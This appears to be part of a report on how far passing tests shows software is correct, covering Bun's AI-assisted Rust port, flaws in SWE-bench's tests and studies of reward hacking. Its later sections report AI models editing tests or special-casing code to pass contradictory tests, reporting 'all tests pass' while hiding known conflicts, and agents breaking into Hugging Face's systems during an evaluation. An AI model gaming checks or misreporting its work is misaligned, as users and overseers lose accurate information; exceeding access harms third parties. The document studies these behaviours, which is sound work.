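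Fuzzing makes up for one weakness of a test suite, because nobody has to think of the inputs or supply the right answers. A fuzzer that tried text files of random length would soon have hit the crash on odd lengths, although Sumner doesn't list reading such files among the features fuzzed. It would not have detected the stray letter in `oxfmtr`, because printing the wrong letter doesn't cause a crash.

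### Kelley's objection

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, objects that Sumner expects too much of the test suite. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) points out that the same tests failed to catch the many bugs that Sumner gives as his reason for leaving Zig. He asks, "What happened to the test suite being sufficient to catch everything?", and questions how passing it could justify accepting a million lines of unreviewed code. In his view, projects get rid of bugs by spending engineers' time on them, whatever the language. Kelley also has a stake in the dispute, since Bun was one of the best-known programs written in Zig and used to donate $60,000 a year to the foundation behind the language. He writes that he resents Sumner.

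His point about the suite is sound. Bun's team ran it on every change to the Zig version, yet in version 1.3.14 one of Bun's main functions, which bundles a project, still leaked about 3 MB of memory on each call. The 19 regressions show that the suite also missed new faults.

Sumner relied on more than the test suite. *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (AkitaOnRails, 2026) defends the port as careful engineering and lists the guide, the trial run, the reviewers and the tests on several platforms. Sumner writes that a change of this size was bound to cause some regressions, and he merged the code three months before its stable release. Most of the bugs he wanted to escape were memory errors, which Rust's compiler can now help catch alongside the tests. But about 4% of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where some of the compiler's checks do not apply. The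 compiler also does not help with the regressions described above, because they were all valid Rust that did something different from the Zig.

Sumner writes that the team was already fuzzing Bun around the clock before the port, but Kelley says the team told him in calls that it was not fuzzing anything. Both could be right if the fuzzing started after those calls.

### What users found

Claude Code users were running the Rust version long before its release. Sumner says Claude Code switched to it on 17 June and "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) confirmed the switch by searching his copy of Claude Code, where he found the version number 1.4.0 when the latest public release of Bun was 1.3.14. The switch shows that Anthropic trusted the port with an important product, but Claude Code is a single program that uses Bun in its own way.

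The cloud company Prisma had a more demanding use because it pauses its customers' applications when they are idle and wakes them on demand. Under Bun 1.3.14, a woken application still treated its dead database connections as live, so new queries waited forever. Sumner quotes Prisma's Alexey Orlenko as saying the Rust version handled this failure and a set of memory leaks "perfectly".

Other reports were less favourable. Soon after the merge, Techzine noted that users were reporting faults that the Zig version did not have (*Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*). In August, Piirainen complained of repeatedly missed release dates and more than 5,000 open proposals for changes (*Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*). He also counted about 15,800 changes in the month before from an automated account called "robobun", compared with 790 from Sumner.

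The stable release came on 20 August. In November, *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a post on the Japanese blog エンジニアノート, described moving two small programs from 1.3.14 to 1.4.4, which broke them in four places. One break occurred because a function that used to return all the waiting data now returned one piece at a time, so the program received only part of its input. The blogger had few tests and mostly checked the programs by starting them and sending them requests.

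Some of the four problems may not be errors in the port. The blogger refers readers to the official list of intended changes, and version 1.4 contained much besides the translation. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,900 fixed issues and a rewritten module for web servers. Someone whose program breaks after the upgrade usually can't tell which change caused it.

### Checking against someone else's program

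Bun's own test suite measures how closely the new version matches what Bun's developers expected of the old one. Many users care more about how well Bun can replace Node.js, the older and more widely used JavaScript runtime. To check this, the team runs Node's own tests on every change. Version 1.4 passes 403 of the 415 tests for web servers and all 18 for the SQLite database, but only 22 of the 110 for the tools that inspect running programs, so Jarred and colleagues say that Bun is not yet fully compatible. Someone who can't read Bun's code can still use these figures to check the part she needs.

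In October the team released `bun check`, another port, this one of Microsoft's typescript-go. It finds type errors in TypeScript code, such as text where a function expects a number. Sumner (2026) reports in *Bun v1.4.3* that it passes all 51,210 of the TypeScript project's conformance tests, but writes that for a program this complex, "conformance tests aren't enough".

Projects in working order would have produced few errors to compare, so the team deliberately misconfigured 72 popular open-source projects, for instance by leaving out packages they needed. It ran `bun check` and `tsc`, the standard TypeScript checker, on each one and required every error to match in file, line, column and error code. One project, Anthropic's TypeScript library, produced 596 errors across 16 configurations with no mismatches.

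When a second program serves as the oracle, nobody has to write down the expected results, so testers can try cases that no test author foresaw. The Zig version of Bun could have been the oracle for the Rust port. If the team had run both versions on the same UTF-16 files of random length, each file would have had a 1 in 2 chance of containing an odd number of bytes, and the chance of missing the crash in ten files would have been 1 in 2^10, or about 0.1%. Someone would still have had to choose that function to test, but would not have needed to suspect that odd lengths were a problem.

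### Could someone else have done it with the same tests?

In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely thinks others can copy Sumner's method if they have an extremely robust test suite, a large budget for AI use, and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well. He notes that the porting guide makes sense to an expert in Rust. For example, it lists standard libraries that Claude should avoid because Bun does that work itself.

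Some of Sumner's checks required much less knowledge. Anyone can compare the number of tests that ran before and after the port, or see how many were skipped. But a newcomer will only think to look if she knows that an AI system might leave tests out or fill a program with stubs. Passing tests can also miss many bugs. In the discussion that xiphias2 started, the developer of tsz, another AI-assisted project, reported that all his tests pass "yet I have a ton of bugs".

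The nesting test would have been harder for her. She would have seen one failing test and a proposal from Claude to change the 25,000 in it to 200,000. To approve the change, she would have had to understand that the old error came from a shortage of stack space, and that the new version no longer ran short at that depth. To someone who doesn't know this, the change looks just like an AI system altering a test to pass it. At least one Hacker News reader with some knowledge of programming took the test changes that way.

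With the same suite and enough money, a newcomer might still have reached the point where every test passed, because the suite already contained years of other people's knowledge of what Bun should do. She would then have had to decide whether to release the code. Sumner waited, and used the time for security reviews, fuzzing and fixing what early users reported. When one reported that page refreshing had broken, he or a colleague could trace the fault to a line missing from release builds. The newcomer would have had to ask Claude what was wrong and rerun the tests, which had all passed despite the fault.

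## SWE-bench: tests written for one solution and used to grade others

Bun's developers wrote their tests for Bun, and Sumner used them to check a new version of the same program. SWE-bench, a widely used measure of how well AI systems fix software, uses tests further from their original purpose. It takes tests that programmers wrote to check one particular fix and grades every other proposed fix with them. Several groups have since checked its results by hand, so there is unusually good evidence of how often such tests accept wrong fixes and reject correct ones.

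### How a task works

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) draws its tasks from 12 popular open-source Python projects. When someone reports a bug in such a project, a programmer may submit a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can merge or reject. Many programmers include a test to show that the bug is gone. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each fix and kept only the pull requests where at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it, which left 2,294 tasks.

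An AI system receives the bug report and the project's code as it stood before the fix, about 438,000 lines on average. It does not see the tests or the human fix. It returns a set of edits, called a patch, which SWE-bench applies before running two groups of tests. The first group contains tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it. In about 60% of the tasks, only one test checks whether the bug is fixed. The second group, typically about 50 tests, passed both before and after the human fix and is used to check that the patch has not broken anything else. The patch counts as correct if every test passes, and nobody reads it.

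### A correct fix refused and a wrong one accepted

Suppose the treasurer's bill-splitter belongs to an open-source project, and a user reports that `split_bill(100, 3)` leaves the restaurant a cent short. A maintainer changes the function to round each share down and then add a cent to as many shares as there are cents left over. She counts the leftover cents in a new function, `leftover_cents`, and adds these tests:

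```
from bills import split_bill, leftover_cents

assert leftover_cents(100, 3) == 1
assert split_bill(100, 3) == [33.34, 33.33, 33.33]
```

If an AI system's patch does the whole calculation inside `split_bill`, it fails at the first line of the test because it has no function called `leftover_cents`. The patch may still be correct, since that name never appeared in the bug report.

If the maintainer had written only the last line, a patch that adds one cent to the first share whenever the total falls short would pass. But splitting $200 among three diners gives $66.66 each with two cents left over, so this patch would still leave the restaurant a cent short. The line would also reject a correct patch that charges the extra cent to the last diner instead of the first.

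### What the engineers checked in 2024

OpenAI suspected that SWE-bench's tests were failing correct solutions and hired 93 professional developers to screen 1,699 of its tasks. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that the library ignored one of a function's settings. The test required a warning that the setting was out of date, in the exact words the maintainers had chosen while discussing the pull request. An AI system that saw only the report had almost no chance of matching that wording.

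Three developers judged whether each task's bug report was too vague to be a fair test and whether its tests would reject valid fixes. OpenAI dropped a task if any of them saw a severe problem. The developers flagged 38.3% of the reports as too vague and 61.1% of the tasks as having tests that might reject valid fixes. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI selected 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original set and 33.2% on the new one. The increase was partly due to the new set's larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

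Both questions were about unfairness to the AI system. The developers could report tests that a wrong patch might pass, but only in a free-form field for other major problems. In one task that OpenAI presents as a good example, a user had reported that an algebra program crashed on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and the test tried exactly that expression. The reviewer gave the test the best possible mark because it would "cover all possible solutions". It would accept every correct fix, but it would also accept a patch that worked only for that expression.

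### Correct fixes that the tests still refuse

The screening also missed many of the flawed tests it was meant to remove. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems from the Verified set that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions.

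In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required solutions to match details of the human fix. One problem asked for a change to Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, so that its diagrams would show variable types. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the request never mentioned, so many valid solutions failed before any test had run. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description left out. For example, one pull request fixed three bugs in a function of SymPy, an algebra program. The task described only one of them, but the tests checked all three. A further 5.1% of the problems had other flaws.

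The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, and unfair tests are one reason a strong model fails. The share comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500 in the Verified set. The audit did not cover the 362 remaining problems in the set.

A pass can also be misleading on such a problem. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the name and linked it to around version 4.1 of Django, the web framework involved. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions from memory. When a test requires something nobody could work out from the bug report, passing it suggests the model had seen the answer. OpenAI stopped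 reporting scores on the Verified set and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

The public set of Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew OpenAI's recommendation of the benchmark. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgements, counting 200 as broken. Engineers, working five to a task, counted 249. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post about a separate audit of the whole set, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

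"Broken" includes tests that are too easy to pass or too strict. Even on the lower count, 27.4% of the tasks are broken, while a model that scores 80.3% fails only 19.7%. The model must therefore have passed broken tasks that make up at least 7.7% of the total, either because the tests didn't check everything or because the model supplied a detail missing from the description.

OpenAI attributes the faults to the tests' origin. Programmers wrote them to confirm a specific change, often after a long discussion with the maintainers, and had no reason to make them fair to someone else's solution.

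### Wrong fixes that the tests accept

Researchers first noticed the opposite error, in which tests pass incorrect programs, on much smaller tasks. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) examined HumanEval, the set of short programming tasks, which averaged fewer than ten tests per task. They built a system called EvalPlus, which used ChatGPT to generate some difficult inputs and then varied them automatically, for instance by adding 1 to a number or dropping an item from a list. This raised the average to 764 tests per task, and GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. One of ChatGPT's programs had passed the original tests despite a bug. It was supposed to return the elements common to two lists in sorted order, but after sorting them it converted the result to a data type that does not keep order.

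In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write more tests for SWE-bench. One task was to make the charting library seaborn handle missing values when fitting a curve to pairs of x and y. The original test covered only data with values missing from both x and y. An AI patch passed it but stopped with an error when only x had missing values. In total, the researchers found 345 wrong patches that SWE-bench had recorded as passes. Just repairing the software that reads the test logs exposed 143 of them. That software had misread some results, for example by treating a line of description as the name of a test.

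SWE-bench also leaves many of a project's own tests unused, because it runs only the test files that the human pull request changed. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all the developers' tests on passing patches from three AI systems, and 7.8% failed. They then used a language model to look for inputs on which a patch and the human fix behaved differently, and found some for 29.6% of the patches. They examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged only 28.6% to be certainly wrong. A patch can differ from the human fix and still be right, especially where the bug report doesn't specify the correct behaviour. Overall, they estimate that about 11% of passing patches were wrong.

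One of those patches was for a bug that stopped a user from creating an ordinary point in SymPy. In a mode that delays calculation, SymPy gave the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted". The AI system removed the error by switching off the check for imaginary coordinates in that mode. SymPy would then also accept points that had imaginary coordinates, but SWE-bench's tests did not check for this.

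*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later preprint with the same lead author as *UTBoost*, gives the highest estimate. The researchers wrote new tests for the Verified set and ran them on 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading systems. The tests rejected 2,184, or 19.8%. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. The researchers read 100 of the rejected patches and found that 47 contained faulty logic and 35 fixed the main case but not others.

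That figure depends on the new tests being valid, and some of them are questionable. In one task, Django had to pass a database password to another program as text. The original test used the password `secret`, while the new one also tried passwords that were not text, such as numbers, and so rejected 25 more patches. But the request, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, is for a new way to pass the password and does not mention numbers. OpenAI's auditors might have objected to this test because it checks something the description left out.

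### What maintainers would merge

The research organisation METR checked patches by asking the people who maintain the projects to read them, rather than by writing more tests. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 tasks from the Verified set. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, and METR did not tell them which patches came from people.

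The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human fixes, all of which had actually been merged. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers would merge 34% of the time scores 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests, compared with 35 points before it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

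For each patch they turned down, the maintainers gave a main reason:

- **Core functionality:** the patch did not properly fix the reported problem, or had bugs of its own.
- **Breaking other code:** the patch fixed the problem but damaged something else.
- **Code quality:** the code was long-winded, for example, or ignored the project's conventions.

In each case, no test in the suite checked for the quality that the maintainer found missing. Someone could have written such a test for the first two. If a patch damages another feature, a test of that feature will fail. Code quality is different because badly written code can give the same results as well-written code. Suppose a patch copies a tax calculation into three places. Every result is right until the tax rate changes and someone updates only one of the copies. A maintainer can detect that risk by reading the patch, but a test of the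 code's current behaviour can't.

Several features of the study may have made the gap larger than it would be in practice. The AI systems had one attempt each, whereas human contributors normally revise a patch after hearing the maintainer's objections. METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the complaints and does not claim to have found a limit on what the systems can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally run, and they covered only three of the 12 projects.

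METR also had the maintainers review 31 rejected patches from 27 tasks. The tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch in only one task. This is far below OpenAI's 59.4%, but OpenAI had examined the tasks most likely to have unfair tests. METR did not choose its 31 patches at random either, and 27 tasks are too few to establish the rate for the whole set.

### Where an AI system gets its expected results

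Language models wrote most of the new tests that exposed these wrong patches. What a model sees when it writes a test largely determines whether the test expresses what the program should do. For *SWE-ABS*, Yu and colleagues gave GPT-5 the bug report, the human fix and the tests that came with the fix. They expected GPT-5 to copy details of the fix, so they had it look for tests that demanded such details, like a particular error message, and rewrite them more generally. When they inspected the results by hand, they found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks still enforced details of the human fix. They corrected those tests before calculating the 19.8%. If they had left out the 53 tasks instead, the new tests would have rejected about 15% of the patches.

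In these cases GPT-5 was copying from a correct program. Copying from a faulty one is more dangerous because, as described earlier, the tests inherit its faults. EvalPlus obtained its expected results by running HumanEval's reference solutions, and Liu and colleagues found that 18 of the 164 were defective. One, meant to recognise valid dates, rejected the 31st of every month because it lacked a pair of brackets. If EvalPlus had taken its expected results from this version, a correct program would have failed for accepting 31 December. Liu and colleagues detected such errors by writing their own solutions and comparing them with the originals. They then replaced all the reference solutions, which took the same skill in writing programs that the tests were supposed to make unnecessary.

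Yu and colleagues took a more cautious approach in *UTBoost*. GPT-4o wrote new tests from the bug report, the project's code and the original tests, without seeing the human fix. When the human fix and an AI patch gave different results on a new test, two experienced testers decided whether the original tests had missed something. This exposed weak tests in only 26 of the 500 Verified tasks, compared with 251 in *SWE-ABS*. Some of the difference may come from *UTBoost*'s older model, and some may come from *SWE-ABS* also planting faults to find gaps in its tests.

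### Rating a test suite by planting faults

Planting faults in this way is called mutation testing. A tool makes many copies of a program, puts one small fault in each, and runs the test suite on every copy. The suite's score is the share of copies that fail at least one test. The 46 deliberate faults that Sion and April used to compare two sets of tests served the same purpose.

The corrected bill-splitter, which gives each leftover cent to a different diner, shows how this works. The table lists three faults and the tests that would catch them.

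| Planted fault | $90 among three | $100 among three | $200 among three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays an extra cent | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| One diner too many pays an extra cent | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Only the first diner ever pays an extra cent | Missed | Missed | Caught |

A suite with only the $90 and $100 tests catches two of the three faults. It misses the wrong fix from the earlier example because it has no test where the bill leaves more than one cent over.

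Traditional tools make mechanical changes, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". For *SWE-ABS*, a language model made more natural mistakes by writing plausible but wrong versions of the human fix that passed the original tests. When a wrong version also passed the new tests, Yu and colleagues had the model write another test to reject it. This step raised the number of tasks in which their tests exposed wrong patches from 198 to 251.

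Programmers more often rate a suite by its coverage, the share of the program that runs during the tests. But a test can run a faulty line without checking its result. Liu and colleagues compared the two measures by cutting their large suite down to about 11 tests per task. GPT-4 scored 86.0% with just enough tests to preserve the coverage and 82.9% with enough to catch the same planted faults. The second score is closer to the 76.2% it had scored on the full suite.

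Someone who can't read code can use a mutation score, because a tool can plant the faults and count how many the tests catch. The faults the tests miss are harder to interpret, because some don't affect what the program does, so no test should fail, and others produce a different but equally acceptable result. Yu and colleagues had three language models vote on whether each altered version was really wrong. The treasurer could instead ask for a bill on which the original and altered versions disagree, and decide for herself which amounts are right, much as TiCoder's users do.

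A high score shows that the tests detect changes to the program, but the program may have been wrong to begin with. Tests copied from the output of the treasurer's first function could catch every planted fault that changes an amount and still accept the function's original error, which leaves the restaurant a cent short.

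## Tests when the producer is trying to pass them

SWE-bench hides its tests from the AI systems it grades, so when a wrong fix passes, it is usually because the tests happen to miss its fault. Many producers can see the tests, run them as often as they like and keep changing the work until it passes. AI companies also train their systems this way. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains that the training tasks come from real software projects and that a system earns the reward by passing the test suite. Such training can encourage reward hacking, in which case more wrong work passes the same tests.

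### How much passing work is correct

Suppose that a share c of the programs submitted for a task is correct, that every correct program passes the test, and that a wrong one passes with probability f. Correct programs then make up c of all submissions, and false passes make up (1 − c)f. The share of passing programs that are correct is therefore:

c / (c + (1 − c)f)

The table applies this formula to 1,000 programs.

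| Correct (c) | Wrong programs that pass (f) | Correct passes | False passes | Share of passes that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 300 | 35 | 90% |
| 1% | 5% | 10 | about 50 | 17% |
| 30% | 50% | 300 | 350 | 46% |

The test is equally good in the first two rows, but in the second the task is so hard that only 1% of the programs are right. As a result, five out of six programs that pass are wrong, even though the producer hasn't gamed the test. In the last row, the producer is as skilled as in the first, but half of its wrong programs pass because it has optimised them for the test.

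Retrying alone can cause this. Suppose each attempt by an AI system at a task it cannot solve has a 5% chance of passing, independently of earlier attempts. If the system may try 14 times, the chance that at least one wrong attempt passes is 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51%. A producer who can see the expected results and store them in the program can push f close to 1. The formula then gives a value close to c, so the buyer learns almost nothing from a pass.

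### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to collapse when people use them for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but the idea is now applied much more widely, usually in the wording quoted in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

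Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting for a high score also selects for luck. Manheim and Garrabrant write the measure as M = G + noise, where G is the true quality. If quality and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a program that scores 20 points above average can be expected to be only 10 points better than average. So when a company keeps whichever of 100 versions passes the most tests, the winner is probably good, but it probably also has faults that those tests happened to miss. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says this seems the easiest form to beat, because anyone who knows how noisy the measure is can discount the score.

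In extremal Goodhart, the measure tracks quality over the usual range but not at the extremes. A programmer who cuts a reporting program's running time from ten seconds to five has probably removed some wasted work. But a search for the fastest possible version may end with one that doesn't produce the report.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure without changing whatever made it informative. Careful teams tend to write many tests and release few bugs, so the number of tests is some evidence of care. If a manager has a tool generate 5,000 tests from the existing code, the number rises but the team is no more careful.

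Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with different aims. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, that the British authorities in India paid a reward for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. Programmers who are paid for each bug they fix may likewise leave bugs to fix later, and surgeons can improve their survival figures by avoiding risky patients. An AI system that writes code to satisfy the tests instead of the request is another example.

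How much harm this does depends on how far the measure can be from the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that optimising the measure can make the true result worse when very large discrepancies are common enough, and that in milder cases it only stops helping. A treasurer who chooses the bill-splitter with the highest score loses little if every wrong one that passes is off by a cent. But if a few of them overcharge people by hundreds of dollars, a long search for high scores may find one of those.

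### Repairing programs by deleting code

Good evidence of this problem predates language models. GenProg, a research system for repairing software, started with a program that failed some of its tests. It tried many changes, guided by how many tests each version passed, until one version passed them all. Its developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 defects.

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, examined the patches and found correct ones for only two of the 105 defects. For 37 of the 55 patched defects, no patch produced the right outputs on the test inputs. Some of the tests had checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, not that its output was right. The other 18 defects had patches that did produce the right outputs, but only about one in nine of these defects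 had a correct repair.

Of the 110 passing patches, 104 had the same effect as a single deletion. Suppose the treasurer's bill-splitter crashes whenever a diner's name has an accent, because the line that prints names on the receipt has a fault. A patch that deletes the line will pass a test that checks only that the crash is gone, but the receipts will no longer show names. Some of the real deletions removed safety checks and created security holes.

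To show how little the tests had measured, Qi and colleagues built a system called Kali that could only remove functionality. It found passing patches for 27 defects and correct patches for three, slightly more than GenProg on both counts.

They also reran GenProg on the defects it had patched wrongly, with repaired tests and new ones that exposed each wrong patch. This time it found no patches. The stronger tests had lowered f, but c was still close to zero. One likely reason is that GenProg could rarely make the needed change. Another system's search included correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could make only three of those patches. GenProg's search also had little to guide it, since most of the programs initially failed only one test, which a version either passed or did not.

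GenProg's developers designed it to search for program versions that passed the tests. Deleting code was often the easiest way to pass, and it involved no intent to deceive.

### Tests that no correct program can pass

When a language model's program passes the tests but is wrong, it can be hard to tell whether the model gamed the tests or made an honest mistake. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this difficulty with tests that contradict the specification. For example, the treasurer might ask for shares that add up to the bill, while a test requires three shares of $33.33 for a $100 bill. Any program that passes that test violates the specification.

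Zhong and colleagues made such versions of 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 smaller programming problems. In one version of each task they changed an expected result, and in the other they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the models not to modify the tests and, if a test was flawed, to stop and explain why.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with a changed result. On the SWE-bench tasks with an added contradiction, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. Rates were much lower on the small problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of those with a changed result. More capable models generally broke the rules more often, though newer Claude models broke them less often than an older one. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote code that treated the tested cases differently from other cases.

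The models could read and edit the tests in these runs. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the cheating rate fell almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Letting the models read the tests but not change them restored their performance on ordinary tasks. It also greatly reduced cheating by Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing tests, but it did not stop models from writing code to fit the tests.

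Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *CheatBench* that a model may reasonably decide a contradictory test is broken, fix it and tell the user. Whether it tells the user matters most when that person can't read the code. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) therefore recorded what models told the user. They gave seven models 20 small tasks under each of six conditions. Each task had four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. They counted an episode as cheating if the model edited the tests or changed its program to pass the incorrect test.

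| Model | Episodes with cheating | Cheating episodes in which it clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 120 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 120 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 of 120 | 23 of 78 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 of 120 | 30 of 83 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 of 120 | 70 of 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 of 120 | 19 of 103 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

The models had some excuse for cheating, because they had been told to follow the specification but also that the task would be accepted once all the tests passed. When Ozer and Nti added one sentence saying that the specification took priority and that reporting a conflict was acceptable, the models did not cheat in any of 280 further episodes.

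According to the two AI models that judged the transcripts, the models recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 454 of the 467 cheating episodes, but only 142 reports explained it clearly. A typical report said that all the tests passed, which was true. Unclear priorities do not explain this silence. Claude models did best in the study, and Claude helped write the data-collection code, so Ozer and Nti published the code and transcripts for others to check.

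Asking a model beforehand did not help predict whether it would cheat, either. GPT-5.6 Sol turned down the shortcut in all 200 workplace dilemmas in an earlier part of the study, but it cheated in 86% of the later coding episodes.

For *CheatBench*, Phan and colleagues gave agents tasks that seemed possible and made clear that they expected honest work, but left the agents a way to cheat. Averaged over ten kinds of work, cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. An agent's cheating rate in one kind of work is a poor predictor of its rate in another. For example, Opus 5.5 never cheated in software engineering but cheated in 62% of mathematical research episodes. Phan and colleagues caution that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they had planned.

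### A measurement that depends on who counts as cheating

Gaming a test can also make it impossible to tell how capable a system is. METR measures capability with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR estimates this by giving the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR (2026) detected more cheating when it ran these tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. Its estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it scored the runs with cheating.

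| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. Counting the runs as failures may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions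 as a result.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### When models game tests more

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports confirmed violations on five sets of tasks for AI agents. The violation rate generally rose with successive model releases until GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. This is weak evidence about the models, because the rate also depends on how many opportunities for violations each task offers. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found rates from 0% to 13.9% among 13 models on a different set of tasks, with large differences between training methods.

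The evidence conflicts on whether models cheat more on harder tasks. Gui found that attempts to obtain the answer instead of working it out were concentrated on the hardest problems, but on *ImpossibleBench* models cheated more on tasks that had been easy before they were made impossible. One possible reason is that a model doesn't need to cheat on an easy task it can solve, but when every task is impossible, difficulty mostly affects how much work it takes to cheat.

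Users can make gaming more likely without meaning to. *Chasing the Public Score* (2026) studied users who kept pressing coding agents for a higher score on a public test. GPT models exploited the test in 61.0% of runs and Claude models in 27.3%, most often by copying or training on the test's answers. In Ozer and Nti's study, telling three of the models they had repeatedly failed raised the cheating rate from 68% to 86%, though this comparison was not planned in advance.

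Remembering earlier work can also make an assistant more likely to modify tests. *The Memory Trap* (2026) repeated *ImpossibleBench* with agents that remembered harmless earlier sessions. The share of sessions in which Claude Opus 4.8 modified the tests rose from 21% to 68%, while the share for Claude Fable 5 rose only from 11% to 14%. A rate measured in a fresh session may therefore not apply to an assistant that someone has used for months.

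### Five defences

The most familiar defence is to hide some tests from the producer. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, such as building a database. The agents could see tests of single features, but not the tests that combined features the specification already required. Zhao and colleagues had a program for each task that passed both sets, so it was possible to pass the hidden tests.

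Nearly all the agents' programs passed the visible tests, but many failed the hidden ones. The pass rates on the two sets differed by at most 21 percentage points on tasks of under 10,000 lines, but by as much as 100 points on tasks of over 25,000 lines. One agent produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs as its "compiler", a program that is supposed to translate code into a form a computer can run. Giving the agents more time did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the gap widened.

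*Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones does not prove that an agent gamed the tests. Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap between visible and hidden results as reward hacking, but an agent may have tried honestly and failed to make the features work together. The buyer gets a false pass either way, but a stricter instruction would help only if the agent was gaming the tests.

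A hidden test also becomes less useful each time the user reports that the work failed it, because the producer learns something about the test. After enough rounds, it is no better than a visible test. Hidden tests also don't always add much to other checks. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that they barely improved the detection of gaming when a language model was already reviewing the work.

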